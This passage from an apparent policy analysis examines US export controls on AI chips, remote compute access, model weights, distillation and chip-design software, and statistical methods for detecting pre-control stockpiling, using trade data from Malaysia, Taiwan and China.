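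In the five countries, recipients headquartered in the United States, or with an American ultimate parent, need no license as long as the supplier reports each transaction to BIS. According to National Law Review, these monthly reports list the parties and their ultimate parents, the final destination, any additional end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. They are due on the first business day of the following month, so the first reports, covering 19 to 30 November, were due by 1 December.

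The exemption covers only delivery. An American cloud company can import 5,000 H100s into Johor without a license, but it needs one if it intends to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese developer.

These requirements give BIS much better information about Southeast Asia. Servers shipped directly from Taiwan to a Malaysian company in October 2026 often left no American record. The same shipment in December should produce a license application or a report, unless one of the few remaining license exceptions applies. But the records begin on the day the rule took effect, so they can't show whether shipments surged in the preceding weeks. They may even make a surge harder to recognize, because officials have no comparable figures from a normal month.

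### The search for capacity in November 2026

On 12 November, three days before BIS announced the rule, Reuters cited three unnamed people in reporting that Chinese companies were trying to secure Nvidia capacity abroad. A major Chinese cloud provider had reportedly discussed locking in such capacity, other companies had contacted data center operators about reserving it, and smaller AI developers were considering the same, according to the Reuters article carried by Hindustan Times.

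They said the companies feared that a scandal over Jensen Huang's ties to a former Megaspeed executive would help pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Commerce Department explicit authority over remote access to controlled technology. The House had passed the bill 369 to 22 in January, and it was waiting in the Senate. The companies were right that a control was close, but it came as a BIS rule rather than a law.

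Reuters described discussions and inquiries, not signed contracts, so it is unknown how much capacity companies secured. Last-minute reservations may also have been of little use. For example, a contract signed on 13 November for service starting in January doesn't appear to qualify for the 90-day relief, because the service had not begun when BIS published the rule.

Two of the three people also said that traders and intermediaries had begun stockpiling restricted Nvidia chips in China's gray market. American controls already barred those chips from China, so the traders were rushing to beat tougher enforcement, not to buy while it was still legal. Middlemen were already buying on a large scale well before November. *Middlemen emerge as ASEAN's No. 2 AI compute buyers* (Ho, 2026) described them in July as the second-largest group of buyers in Southeast Asia, so their purchases before the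 rule may include a good deal of ordinary trade.

### Where a reservation leaves a trace

Customs statistics can't show a rush for rented capacity because no goods cross a border when a customer reserves chips. Suppose a Malaysian operator imports 1,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in June. In November, a Chinese developer reserves all of them for the following year at $7.72 an hour each, or about $68 million in total. Malaysia's trade figures rise in June when the chips arrive, but the November reservation doesn't affect them.

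The reservation does leave other records. Both companies have a contract, and the operator's booking system marks the chips as taken. Any deposit appears in the operator's accounts as a customer prepayment. The access logs are empty until January, and would stay empty if the developer reserved the chips only as a precaution. An official looking for stockpiled computing power therefore has to compare bookings with use, much as an inspector compares delivered chips with running ones.

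Lenders may know who the customer is before customs does if the operator has not yet bought the hardware. CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, a Financial Times report, says the Singapore cloud company Aolani planned to lease advanced computing power to ByteDance. After the rule came out, some bankers who had agreed to finance the project stopped issuing credit worth about $500 million, and ByteDance considered dropping the deal. The loan files would have identified ByteDance as the intended customer even if no server had crossed a border.

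Rental prices are another possible sign and are available within days. Mint's *US closed cloud loophole for China* cites a Liquid Compute index in which the hourly price of renting a B300 fell about 7 percent, from $7.72 in late October to $7.19 about a week after the rule took effect. That is consistent with Chinese customers leaving the market, but two prices a month apart can't show whether a rush pushed the price up in between.

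### Chips without customers

After the rule took effect, some of the hardware meant for Chinese renters came up for sale. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a CNBC report that sellers were offering thousands of B300s. Jack Duhamel, president of the marketplace GPU Mart, attributed the increase in offers directly to the rule and said one seller had given it as the reason. Two other people said the chips had been meant for data centers that rent to Chinese companies.

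The sales show that buyers had acquired, or at least ordered, large numbers of chips for Chinese demand, but not when. If buyers placed most of the orders in September and October, after the August leak, that would suggest a rush. If the orders date from the spring, the owners were probably building for customers they expected to keep. Invoices and delivery dates could settle this, but the press reports don't include them.

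The surplus also creates a risk of diversion, because an operator that has lost its tenants may accept an offer without asking much about the buyer. In the five countries, selling covered chips to another local company now generally requires a license, but a buyer willing to smuggle the chips won't apply for one.

CNA reports that it is unclear whether Nvidia's halt on server shipments to four of the five countries is temporary. It also reports that Nvidia booked $104 billion of revenue through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, up 72 percent. The subsidiary also records some sales to Taiwan and China, so its revenue does not measure Southeast Asian demand.

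### Objections to the rule

Cloud companies complain that they can't comply in time. An executive at one of them told the Financial Times that nobody knew how to apply for the license and called the result "sheer chaos". Sources also disagree about what the license is for. The newspaper reports that cloud providers must prove that their users include no restricted companies. The law firms interpret the license as being for data centers that serve such companies and want to continue, so an operator with no such customers wouldn't need one. An operator that follows the newspaper's version might apply unnecessarily, or drop customers it could have sought permission to keep.

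WilmerHale raises a more basic objection, that BIS may lack the authority for parts of the rule. The agency had long advised that providing computing power was not an export. It also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it assumed it needed new powers. Congress has not passed the act. If a court agreed with WilmerHale, the license requirement for physical shipments to the five countries would be easier to defend than the control on renting, because BIS's power over exports of goods is well established.

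The argument for the rule is that controls on shipments did little to stop Chinese developers from renting the same chips in Southeast Asia. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer told CNBC that the rule was meant "to close off indirect access", whether by smuggling or by renting. BIS will review applications under the new control case by case instead of presuming denial, so it could still approve some rentals. It is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

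Malaysia has not openly opposed the rule. Johari said on 18 November that data centers should comply, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The government has reason to be cautious. The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) reports that BIS will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or new license requirements. By 24 November, the United States had also added seven companies to the Entity List, including Megaspeed, Speedmatrix and the Alibaba subsidiary that financed it. Tan reports that Malaysia's investment agency will advise data centers not to host or serve the seven companies.

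### Malaysia's disclosure plan

Malaysia also plans to collect its own records. On 12 November, Johari said a new law would require data centers to disclose their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import. The government also wants to know who operates each site and which large cloud companies use it. At the time, 55 of 117 approved projects were operating, so many of the chips for the rest may not have arrived. If disclosure started soon, it could cover those deliveries from the beginning.

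The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* reports that the government expects to bring the bill to Parliament in 2027, probably too late for the relief period that ends in February. The declaration requirement will cover only chips subject to American export controls. Johari's ministry had no details yet about operators' customers in China and was still asking Washington to clarify the rule.

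Operators may not have those details either. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told the newspaper that most are bound by confidentiality agreements with their clients. A colocation company, which rents out space and power for other companies' servers, may not know who uses the computing power. It could report that a tenant brought in 4,000 chips and drew 5 megawatts without knowing that a developer in Beijing was using all the chips.

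Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* argues that it is "virtually impossible" to tell how many chips a site has from its power use alone. At 1 to 1.6 kilowatts per chip, a 10-megawatt reading could mean anywhere from 6,250 to 10,000 H100s, and the range would differ for newer chips. Power readings are more useful for finding large gaps, as in the Johor example. Johari did not say whether operators would have to disclose chip models and serial numbers or whether officials would inspect the sites. Both measures would narrow the range considerably.

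Malaysia also intends to bill data centers for power they reserve but don't use. This could help date a rush of chip shipments, because the monthly bills would show whether a site had unused power reserved when its chips arrived.

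## Transfers of models and software

A developer that can't import chips or rent them abroad may still be able to get a finished model. A model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, are stored in an ordinary computer file, and anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model. A company must acquire every chip it uses, but it needs to obtain a model only once, because it can copy the file to every server it owns. Sending a copy doesn't reduce the sender's stock, and the file doesn't go through customs when it crosses a border.

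Inspectors can't use a material balance to track models. The method works for chips, where inspectors compare a chipmaker's output with the chips they find, because a chip that leaves one building is no longer there. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so inspectors who find it on the developer's servers still don't know how many copies exist elsewhere.

### A terabyte in 13 minutes

Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and its developer stores each one in a single byte. The file is one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A connection that carries 10 gigabits per second needs

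8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second = 800 seconds

or about 13 minutes. Slower connections and more precise storage lengthen the transfer, but not by enough to matter in a control window of weeks:

| Bytes per parameter | File size | At 100 megabits per second | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 terabytes | 44 hours | 4.4 hours | 27 minutes |
| 1 | 1 terabyte | 22 hours | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
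| 0.5 | 0.5 terabytes | 11 hours | 1.1 hours | 7 minutes |

Training such a model takes far longer. At 40 percent of their rated speed, 30,000 H100s would need more than three months to perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold the United States once set for controlling the export of model weights.

Monthly records can't be used to detect a one-terabyte transfer. A data center with a 100-gigabit connection that is half full on average sends out about 540 terabytes a day, so one more terabyte raises that day's traffic by 0.2 percent. If a courier carries the file on a portable drive instead, customs may record only a drive worth a few hundred dollars.

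A developer might detect a transfer of model weights from its own logs, which can show which account opened the weight files, how much data left the servers and where it went. It can also limit outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights. With a limit of 10 gigabytes a day, a one-terabyte file would take 100 days to leave, which gives security staff time to notice. Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in May 2025. But the logs belong to the developer, and they don't track what happens to the weights after the first copy is made. Insiders can also take valuable files without anyone noticing in time. The House Select Committee on the CCP, a congressional committee on competition with China, cites the January 2026 conviction of a former Google engineer who stole more than 1,000 files on the company's AI computing systems.

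A stockpiled model still needs chips to run. Holding a one-terabyte model in memory takes at least 13 H100s, which have 80 gigabytes each, and serving millions of users takes thousands. Models also become outdated quickly, and a copy made before a control takes effect doesn't improve when the developer releases a better version.

### The control on closed weights

The United States introduced its first specific control on model weights in January 2025, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS reasoned in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that a model's design and supporting code are often public or fairly easy to reconstruct, so the weights are the part worth protecting. It also argued that exporting an advanced model to any country, even an ally with strong controls, increases the risk of theft.

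The new classification, ECCN 4E091, covered the closed weights (those the developer keeps private) of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), it excluded open weights, which anyone can download, and closed models trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best open model. The threshold would therefore have risen as open models improved.

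A closed model built on an open one fell under the control only if the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 percent of the total, whichever was higher. A company that started with an open model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations could add up to 10²⁶, a quarter of the new total, without a license.

Sending controlled weights to any foreign country required a license unless an exception applied. BIS would have presumed denial for companies headquartered outside the United States and its 18 favored allies. Companies from those 19 countries could use an exception if they stored the weights outside China and the other restricted countries, in a facility that met certain security standards.

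That exception would have left BIS with very little information about exports of model weights. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of the text in a database of AI laws, shows that exporters using the exception for large quantities of chips had to get a certificate from the recipient and send it to BIS, but exporters of weights did not. An American developer could have copied its best model to its own servers in Tokyo or Kuala Lumpur, and the only record would have been in the company's own files, which export rules generally require it to keep for five years.

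License applications would have been the main official record, but there would probably have been few of them because of the presumption of denial. The rule also told cloud providers to be wary of customers from outside the allied group who were training models above the threshold, and to ask them whether they intended to export the weights. The providers' notes might have shown plans for a transfer before it happened.

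The security standards for storage would have applied from January 2026, eight months after most of the rule. The savings clause protected shipments "aboard a carrier" on 15 May 2025 if they arrived by 16 June. That wording suits chips but is almost meaningless for a model file that arrives in 13 minutes, because a developer could have copied the model on 14 May.

However, developers had little to send abroad before the control took effect. Perkins Coie noted that the threshold was about twice the computing power used to train the most advanced models at the time. Epoch AI later estimated that Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, had exceeded the threshold, so the control might have covered at least one model by May. No published figures show whether developers rushed to transfer model weights abroad.

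When BIS dropped the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it left the text in the regulations. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. ECCN 4E091 therefore remained in the regulations, without effect, for another 18 months. Holland & Knight explains that the November 2026 remote-access rule removed it, along with the provision that had extended it to weights trained abroad on American-controlled chips.

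### What US law covers now

With 4E091 gone, no entry on the US control list specifically covers model weights. Sending closed weights to an ordinary foreign company generally needs no license, but the restrictions on embargoed countries, blacklisted companies, and military and weapons uses still apply. Under a May 2025 policy statement, summarized by Mondaq, a foreign company could be added to the Entity List for training a model for a Chinese company if the model could support military or weapons uses.

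The current rules control models mainly through the chips that train and run them. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the November rule covers computing power that a customer uses to supply models to Chinese companies as well as to train models for them. If a Singapore company rents 1,000 H100s in Johor and uses them all to run a model for customers in Shanghai, the chip supplier may need a license even though no Chinese company rents a chip. Running the same model on 500 H100s would stay below the rule's threshold.

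According to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, exporters seeking to sell chips to China under the January 2026 license terms must verify restrictions on remote users, including limits on transfers of model weights. Those limits apply only where the licensed chips are involved.

The November rule doesn't cover chips in American data centers, because nobody has exported them. National Law Review points out that the rule's text refers to foreign data centers. A Chinese developer could therefore train a model on rented chips in Virginia and download the weights, and the rule would cover neither step, though the general restrictions on users and uses could still prohibit this.

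### Four routes and their records

People outside a developer's company can obtain a model or its abilities in four main ways, apart from theft. Each leaves a different record:

| Route | What the recipient gets | Main record | What the record misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed copy on an ally's servers | The weights, under contract | Contracts and transfer logs | Copies made later |
| Remote access | Answers from the model | Account and usage data | The real user, if someone else holds the account |
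| Public download of open weights | The weights | Download counts | Copies from other sites or from earlier downloaders |
| Training another model on the answers | A new model with some of the same abilities | Unusual query volumes | Activity spread over many accounts |

When a company licenses a copy of a model, the contract is often more useful than the transfer log for detecting a rush to beat export controls. Suppose a Japanese telecom company expects to install a model in March but hears in November that a control is coming. It could sign at once and receive the weights the same day, four months before its servers are ready. The log would show one ordinary transfer, but the contract and delivery schedule would show that the company had made the delivery date earlier.

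Users can't stockpile models through remote access, because they never receive the weights. BIS has long distinguished between downloading software and using it remotely. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains that the agency treats making software available for download abroad as an export. But it has not treated use of software on an American server as an export if the foreign user can't download it and receives no code, license key or controlled technology. A user who expects to lose access can save answers or sign a longer contract, but prepaid credit is worthless once the developer closes the account.

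Download counts for open weights are public but unreliable. One company can add hundreds of downloads if its servers fetch the file each time they start, while another can download it once, copy it to all its data centers and share it with customers. Withdrawing a model has little effect once others have copies. After the American company Runway removed an image model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, from the sharing site Hugging Face in August 2024, users who had copies uploaded them again. A jump in downloads before a control takes effect may therefore add almost nothing to foreign access, since the first copy downloaded can already be shared.

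### Access for allied governments

Developers can also give selected governments access to models they restrict for everyone else. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported in September 2026 that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, with some of OpenAI's safeguards against use in cyberattacks switched off. An allied government could therefore study abilities that were, for a time, unavailable to the public.

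A developer can allow this kind of testing without handing over the weights by giving officials an account on its own servers, recording what they ask and closing the account when the tests end. A government that wants to run the model on classified data may insist on a copy inside its own network, where the developer can't see the logs. If Washington later restricts access, the developer can close an account, but a government with its own copy can keep using the model unless the contract and some technical lock prevent it.

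An ally that expects export controls on a model has reason to ask early for a copy of it instead of an account to use it. No public register lists which governments have access to restricted models or on what terms, so outsiders can't tell whether any have asked for copies. Such a request would also be weak evidence that an ally is rushing to get the model before controls take effect, because governments have ordinary security reasons to keep sensitive work on their own servers.

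### Training a model on another model's answers

In distillation, a developer asks an existing model a large number of questions and trains a new model on the answers. Companies use the technique lawfully to make small, cheap versions of their own models, but the big American developers forbid customers to use it to build competing ones. The new model rarely matches the original in everything, but its developer saves much of the cost of finding out how to produce good answers.

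The House Select Committee on the CCP collected three disclosures developers made in 2026. Anthropic reported more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which it attributed to the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Google reported a sharp rise in attempts to copy its Gemini models, including one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts, and said the attempts did not come only from China. OpenAI gave no total, but said most of the activity it had seen appeared to originate in China and some in Russia.

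These figures can't be added into a total because Anthropic's covers three companies' campaigns, Google's covers a single campaign, and each developer counts only what it detected. The developers also compete with the companies they accuse and, to varying degrees, favor stronger controls on them. Still, only the developers have the logs, so their disclosures are the best public evidence of how common this copying is.

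Anthropic's numbers also show why a developer has to look at accounts together. Accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which over 100 days would be fewer than seven a day, no more than an ordinary office worker might have. Large volumes alone don't prove copying either, because a company that uses a model to summarize millions of documents would also generate them.

The network traffic is even less revealing. If each answer were 1,000 words long, or about 6 kilobytes, all 16 million would total less than 100 gigabytes, a tenth of the size of the trillion-parameter model.

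The finished model can provide a second kind of evidence. OpenAI told the committee that DeepSeek's R1 reasoned and phrased its answers similarly to OpenAI's models. But the internet contains a lot of text from OpenAI's models, so a model trained on ordinary web pages will also show some of these similarities.

Current export rules don't clearly cover this kind of copying. BIS's traditional position suggests that giving a user only answers is not an export. The committee recommends that BIS consider DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax for the Entity List. It also wants Congress to define copying that breaks a developer's access rules or terms of service as a controlled transfer of technology. Such a bill would create its own control window before it took effect, in which another developer could collect answers for later training. This would take many queries, so the developer being copied would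 have a better chance of noticing it than a single download of weights.

### Was there a rush before OpenAI's block?

In late June 2024, OpenAI warned users in China that it would block their access to its API from 9 July. China was already missing from the company's list of supported countries, but many developers there had found ways to use the service. They had about two weeks to save answers or move their products to another model.

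A rush would have appeared in OpenAI's logs as a rise in queries from those users after the warning, followed by a collapse on 9 July. No published figures show whether this happened. The 2026 disclosures describe later activity and don't give daily volumes.

Ordinary users had little reason to stockpile answers, because a replacement would cost them little extra. Chinese companies, including Baidu and Alibaba, offered free or cheap use of their models, and Microsoft continued to sell eligible Chinese customers access to OpenAI's models through its cloud service. A developer collecting training data had more to lose, but it could also look for another way to get access after the block. The committee reports that Chinese users kept access to American models through resellers and foreign intermediaries even after developers tightened their checks. A rise in queries before the deadline would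 therefore be easier to interpret alongside figures for suspected resellers after it.

### Chip-design software

Sellers of chip-design software can limit the value of a stockpiled copy. Engineers use this software, called electronic design automation (EDA), to lay out billions of transistors and check the design before a factory makes the chip. According to the committee, Chinese designers still depend on three suppliers, the American companies Synopsys and Cadence and the German-owned Siemens EDA, although Beijing supports domestic alternatives such as Empyrean and Primarius.

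In late May 2025, BIS sent the three suppliers letters that immediately required a license for sales of this software to China. Synopsys stopped sales and services there. On 2 July, BIS withdrew the letters as part of a trade truce in which China eased its controls on rare earths, metals used in many electronic products. The restriction lasted about five to six weeks, depending on when each company received its letter.

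Chinese designers kept the programs already on their computers, but such programs usually need a license key that expires, often after about three years. BIS clarified in December 2024 that keys need the same permission as the software they unlock. A control can therefore stop renewals even for programs delivered years earlier.

A design company with 300 three-year licenses that expire at an even pace would lose 100 a year if it couldn't renew them, so it would lose only about ten in a five-week cut-off. If it heard of the control beforehand and renewed everything, it would keep all 300 for another three years. The supplier would see 300 renewals in a few days from a customer that normally renews about two a week. That surge is a much clearer sign of stockpiling than a download count, and the supplier can detect it from its own renewal dates.

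Stockpiled chip design software also becomes less useful without updates and support. The software relies on technical files that describe what a chip factory's machines can make. Factories revise these files, and an old version of the software may not work with the newest ones. Engineers also rely on the supplier to fix faults. A company that designs chips for an older, stable manufacturing process might use the same version for years, while one working on the most advanced chips could have problems within months. A cracked copy that ignores the expiry date works without a key but still lacks updates.

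The letters gave customers no official period in which to rush purchases. After July, Chinese customers had good reason to renew early in case the restriction returned. Synopsys and Cadence publish their revenue from China but not the number or timing of renewals there, so it is impossible to tell from their accounts whether customers did this. Synopsys said the restrictions had disrupted new design projects in China and contributed to its weak results for the quarter to July. Lower revenue in that quarter could hide early renewals by customers whose projects went ahead.

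The suppliers' records are also accurate only if customers give their real names. Cadence agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy and pay more than $140 million over software sales to China's National University of Defense Technology, a military university on the Entity List. The committee reports that the software went through front entities, so an analyst who searched the license records for only the university's name could have missed those sales.

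## How to tell a rush from ordinary growth

If a software supplier that normally handles two renewals a week gets 300 in a few days, it can recognize a rush without statistics. Shipments of AI hardware are harder to judge because they have grown so fast and so unevenly that even a doubling may be normal. An analyst has to estimate what sellers would have shipped without the control, then check whether actual shipments exceed that estimate by more than such estimates are usually off.

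### Measuring the excess

The calculation has five steps:

1. Choose a series in which the controlled good makes up much of the total.
2. Fix the date of the first credible signal of the control, before looking at what happened next.
3. Forecast each later month, using only data from before that date.
4. Subtract each forecast from the actual flow and add up the differences.
5. Compare the sum with the errors that the same method made in the past.

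Suppose the forecast is 100 units a month, and past forecasts were typically wrong by 15. In the three months after a leak, actual flows are 130, 150 and 190, so the excess is 30 + 50 + 90 = 170. If the monthly errors are independent, the standard error of a three-month total is 15 × √3, or about 26. The excess is about 6.5 times that, far more than chance would normally produce.

Forecast errors are seldom independent, though. A forecast that misses a new data center in one month will probably miss it in the next. If every pair of monthly errors has a correlation of ρ, the standard error over n months is

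σ × √(n + n(n − 1)ρ)

where σ is the error for a single month. The same excess then looks less impressive:

| Correlation between monthly errors | Standard error of the total | Excess in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26 | 6.5 |
| 0.5 | 37 | 4.6 |
| 1 | 45 | 3.8 |

A safer method is to forecast the totals for many past three-month periods and measure how far they were from the actual totals. If the forecasts were typically off by 60, the excess is only 2.8 standard errors.

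A forecast that leaves out existing growth makes the excess too large. If shipments were already growing by 10 percent a month, the forecasts should have been 110, 121 and 133, and the excess falls from 170 to 106.

The choice of series can also create a false jump, because two countries may classify the same goods differently. In July 2025, the United States recorded $8.9 billion of imports from Taiwan under the main server code, while Taiwan recorded $3.9 billion of exports under it, according to data in the Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom, Accessible Data* (2026). For the three main computer codes combined, the figures nearly matched, at $12.9 billion and $13.3 billion. An analyst following Taiwan's server code alone would have missed more than half of the server trade that the United States recorded.

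The estimated excess in China's imports in March 2025, the month before the H20 license requirement, depends heavily on the forecast used. In the same Federal Reserve data, China and Hong Kong imported $18.7 billion of AI-related goods in March, up from $8.8 billion in February. Using the average of the previous six months, $9.7 billion, as the forecast gives an excess of $9.0 billion. But imports rise every March after the Lunar New Year, by an average of 40 percent over the previous three years. Adding 40 percent to February's imports gives a forecast of $12.3 billion and reduces the excess to $6.4 billion.

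Even the lower figure is more than Nvidia's entire Chinese revenue for the quarter, so much of the excess was probably other goods, or goods counted twice in Hong Kong.

### Change-point tests and running sums

A change-point test checks whether the average level of a series has shifted. For a known date, the usual statistic is

t = (average after − average before) ÷ (s × √(1/a + 1/b))

where s is the typical monthly variation, and a and b are the numbers of months after and before the date. If the invented series averaged 100 over the twelve months before the leak, t is 56.7 ÷ 9.7, or about 5.9. This is slightly less than 6.5 because the formula allows for error in the earlier average.

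If the date buyers first heard of a control is unknown, the analyst can calculate t for every possible date and take the largest value. Trying many dates makes a high value more likely by chance, so the threshold for a meaningful result rises from about 2 to about 3.

The test assumes the series was level before the break, but trade in AI hardware rarely is. World imports in the Federal Reserve series rose 82 percent between February and July 2024. A test for a single break would probably find one in that period, although the main cause was the data center boom.

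A running-sum alarm, which statisticians call a CUSUM, is better suited to watching a series as new figures arrive. Each month the analyst updates

S = the larger of 0 and (previous S + (actual − forecast) ÷ σ − k)

and raises an alarm when S passes a limit h. The allowance k, often 0.5, stops small deviations from adding up. In the invented example, S is 1.5 after the first month, 4.3 after the second and 9.8 after the third. With a limit of 4, the alarm comes in the second month, before the largest shipments.

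With these settings and accurate forecasts, a single series gives a false alarm about once in 28 years, so an agency watching 100 series would get three or four a year. But if growth keeps actual flows just 7.5 units above the forecast, each series gives a false alarm roughly every 27 months, or about 44 a year across all 100. Updating the forecasts often reduces this problem, but it can also make the start of a slow rush part of the baseline.

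### Goods and destinations that no control covers

An analyst can also compare the controlled trade with similar trade that the control leaves alone:

effect = (change in controlled trade) − (change in comparison trade)

If monthly shipments of a controlled product rise from 100 to 157 while those of an uncontrolled product rise from 100 to 130, the estimated effect is 57 − 30 = 27 units a month. Comparing percentage changes works better when the two series differ greatly in size.

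The method assumes that the controlled goods and the goods they are compared with would have grown alike without the control. Ordinary goods are therefore a poor comparison for AI hardware. Waugh (2026), in *Trade in AI-Related Products*, finds that American imports of AI-related products began growing faster than other imports in early 2024, and that the others grew by only 3 percent over the period studied. Comparing AI servers with furniture, for example, would make almost any month since then look like a rush.

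The formula also assumes that the rush doesn't affect the comparison group. A seller with no spare capacity might send 20 extra units to a country facing a control by diverting them from the comparison country. Shipments to the first country would then rise from 100 to 120, those to the comparison country would fall from 100 to 80, and the formula would give an effect of 40, twice the true figure. Chinese exporters similarly prioritized American orders before the 2025 tariffs.

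### Why a fall after a ban proves little

A slump in shipments after a ban doesn't confirm that there was a rush, because a ban cuts shipments whether or not anyone stockpiled. Analysts often treat it as confirmation, since a rush uses up later demand. But if a country usually imports 100 chips a month and imports none after a ban, the fall looks much the same whether it imported 100 or 190 in the last month before the ban.

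China's export controls on gallium and germanium, two metals used in chipmaking, are a good example because the dates are clear. According to Deloitte's *China imposes export controls on gallium and germanium related Items* (2023), the government announced the license requirement on 3 July 2023 and put it into force on 1 August, so foreign buyers had four weeks' notice.

| Period | Germanium exports | Gallium exports |
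|---|---|---|
| Monthly average, 2022 | | 7.90 tonnes |
| July 2022 | | 7.67 tonnes |
| Monthly average, January to June 2023 | About 4.6 tonnes | About 2.9 tonnes |
| July 2023 | 8.63 tonnes | 5.15 tonnes |
| August 2023 | 0 | 0 |
| September 2023 | | 0 |
| December 2023 | | 7.03 tonnes |

The figures for the two Julys and August come from Chinese customs data in *China exports of germanium, gallium products stall in August* (2023), a Reuters report published in The Star. The averages for early 2023 are less certain because they come from subtracting July from totals that TechPowerUp, a technology site, attributes to Reuters, and they assume those totals include July. A CNN report by He gives a slightly lower July figure for germanium, 8.1 tonnes.

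Germanium exports more than doubled between June and July, reaching about 4 tonnes above the average for the first half of the year. Given the announcement on 3 July, a rush is the most likely explanation. Whether gallium exports also show a rush depends on the baseline. July's exports were 76 percent above the average for early 2023 but 33 percent below July 2022. Because exports had already fallen sharply before the announcement, the early 2023 average is probably the better baseline, which would make July a small rush.

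The zero exports in August add almost nothing to this evidence, because Metal Tech News (2023) attributes them mainly to the new application and approval process. The quantities support that explanation. July's excess was less than one month's normal exports for either metal, so buyers using up their stocks could not explain two months without any gallium exports. Fastmarkets, a price-reporting agency, reports that gallium exports were well below historical levels from August to November and recovered in December.

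A broader category would have hidden most of the July jump. Zhang reports in the South China Morning Post that exports of gallium, germanium and related products rose only 12.1 percent from June to July, to $121 million. The two metals accounted for roughly $15 million of that at that summer's prices. Another customs code combines germanium oxides with zirconium dioxide, a common industrial material. A Reuters report carried by WHBL, an American radio station, notes that exports under that code rose from 1,034 tonnes in August to 1,420 in September, with no way to tell whether they included any germanium.

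### Taiwan's exports to Malaysia in 2025

The AI Diffusion Rule gives a better test because BIS abandoned it two days before its main deadline of 15 May 2025. Shipments to Malaysia could continue as before, so the rule itself can't explain a later fall. Shipments should have dropped if buyers had brought purchases forward, but stayed high if they were simply building data centers.

The best-known figure is from Tom's Hardware, which reported that Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia rose 366 percent between March 2024 and March 2025, from $402 million to $1.87 billion. TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) gives $2.40 billion, up 1,390 percent. It labels this figure as March's, but it is almost certainly April's, because it conflicts with the March value in the same official database. The two growth rates differ so much mainly because exports were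 very low in April 2024. Exports grew 28 percent from March to April 2025.

A longer series shows how little the growth rates establish. Nenni, in *Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Malaysia Break New Record*, reposts an X user's tally of Taiwanese data: $1.12 billion in January 2025, $0.63 billion in February, $1.96 billion in March and $2.74 billion in April. The tally calls these goods GPUs, but Taiwan's public database doesn't separate GPUs from other computer equipment. The total for the four months is $6.4 billion, and the excess depends almost entirely on the forecast:

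| Forecast | Expected over four months | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| Same monthly average as in 2024 | $1.6 billion | $4.8 billion |
| Same yearly growth as from 2023 to 2024 | $6.2 billion | $0.2 billion |

The rise in spring is therefore weak evidence by itself, and the months after the deadline matter more. No complete monthly series for computers alone is available for that period, but the Taiwan ASEAN Studies Center (2025) publishes totals for all goods from the official trade database:

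| Month in 2025 | Taiwan's exports to Malaysia | Taiwan's exports to Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| March | $3.60 billion | $3.42 billion |
| April | $4.24 billion | $3.07 billion |
| May | $2.61 billion | $2.73 billion |
| June | $2.51 billion | $3.28 billion |
| August | $3.74 billion | $3.22 billion |
| September | $3.05 billion | $3.22 billion |
| October | $3.51 billion | $3.88 billion |
| November | $2.88 billion | $3.16 billion |

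Exports to Malaysia fell 38 percent from April to May, according to Taiwan ASEAN Studies Center figures. Computers probably account for most of the fall. Exports of other goods were about $1.7 billion in March and $1.8 billion in April. If they stayed at $1.8 billion in May and June, computer exports fell from $2.4 billion in April to about $0.8 billion in May and $0.7 billion in June.

Malaysian records also show a decline. *Malaysia-Taiwan trade surges 36.8% to RM92.77bil in first five months of 2025* (The Star, 2025) reports imports from Taiwan of 60.47 billion ringgit from January to May, an average of 12.1 billion a month. *Prestasi Perdagangan Malaysia Jun 2025* (2025), from Malaysia's trade promotion agency, MATRADE, gives a June figure of 9.86 billion, 18 percent below that average.

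The later months give an estimate of the size of the rush. From August to November, total exports averaged $3.3 billion a month. Exports were $1.3 billion above that pace in March and April combined, and $1.5 billion below it in May and June combined. The two amounts nearly match, as they would if buyers had made about $1.3 billion of purchases a month or two early. That would be about a third of the increase in computer exports compared with March and April 2024, and ordinary growth would explain the rest.

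The August rebound makes the estimate less certain. TrendForce cites a Bloomberg report that Washington was drafting a new license requirement for chips going to Malaysia and Thailand. If news of that draft started a second rush, the later average is too high and the spring rush was larger than $1.3 billion. The missing July figure could also change the result.

### Other explanations for the rise and fall

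Tariffs could explain part of the pattern. *Taiwan's exports surged to record high for 19th straight month in May* (Lokmat Times) reports that foreign buyers sped up orders during a 90-day pause in new American tariffs, which was due to end in early July. Taiwan's exports to the United States rose 87.4 percent in May from a year earlier, to $15.52 billion, according to Taipei Times (2025). Suppliers short of servers may have sent American customers machines that would otherwise have gone to Malaysia.

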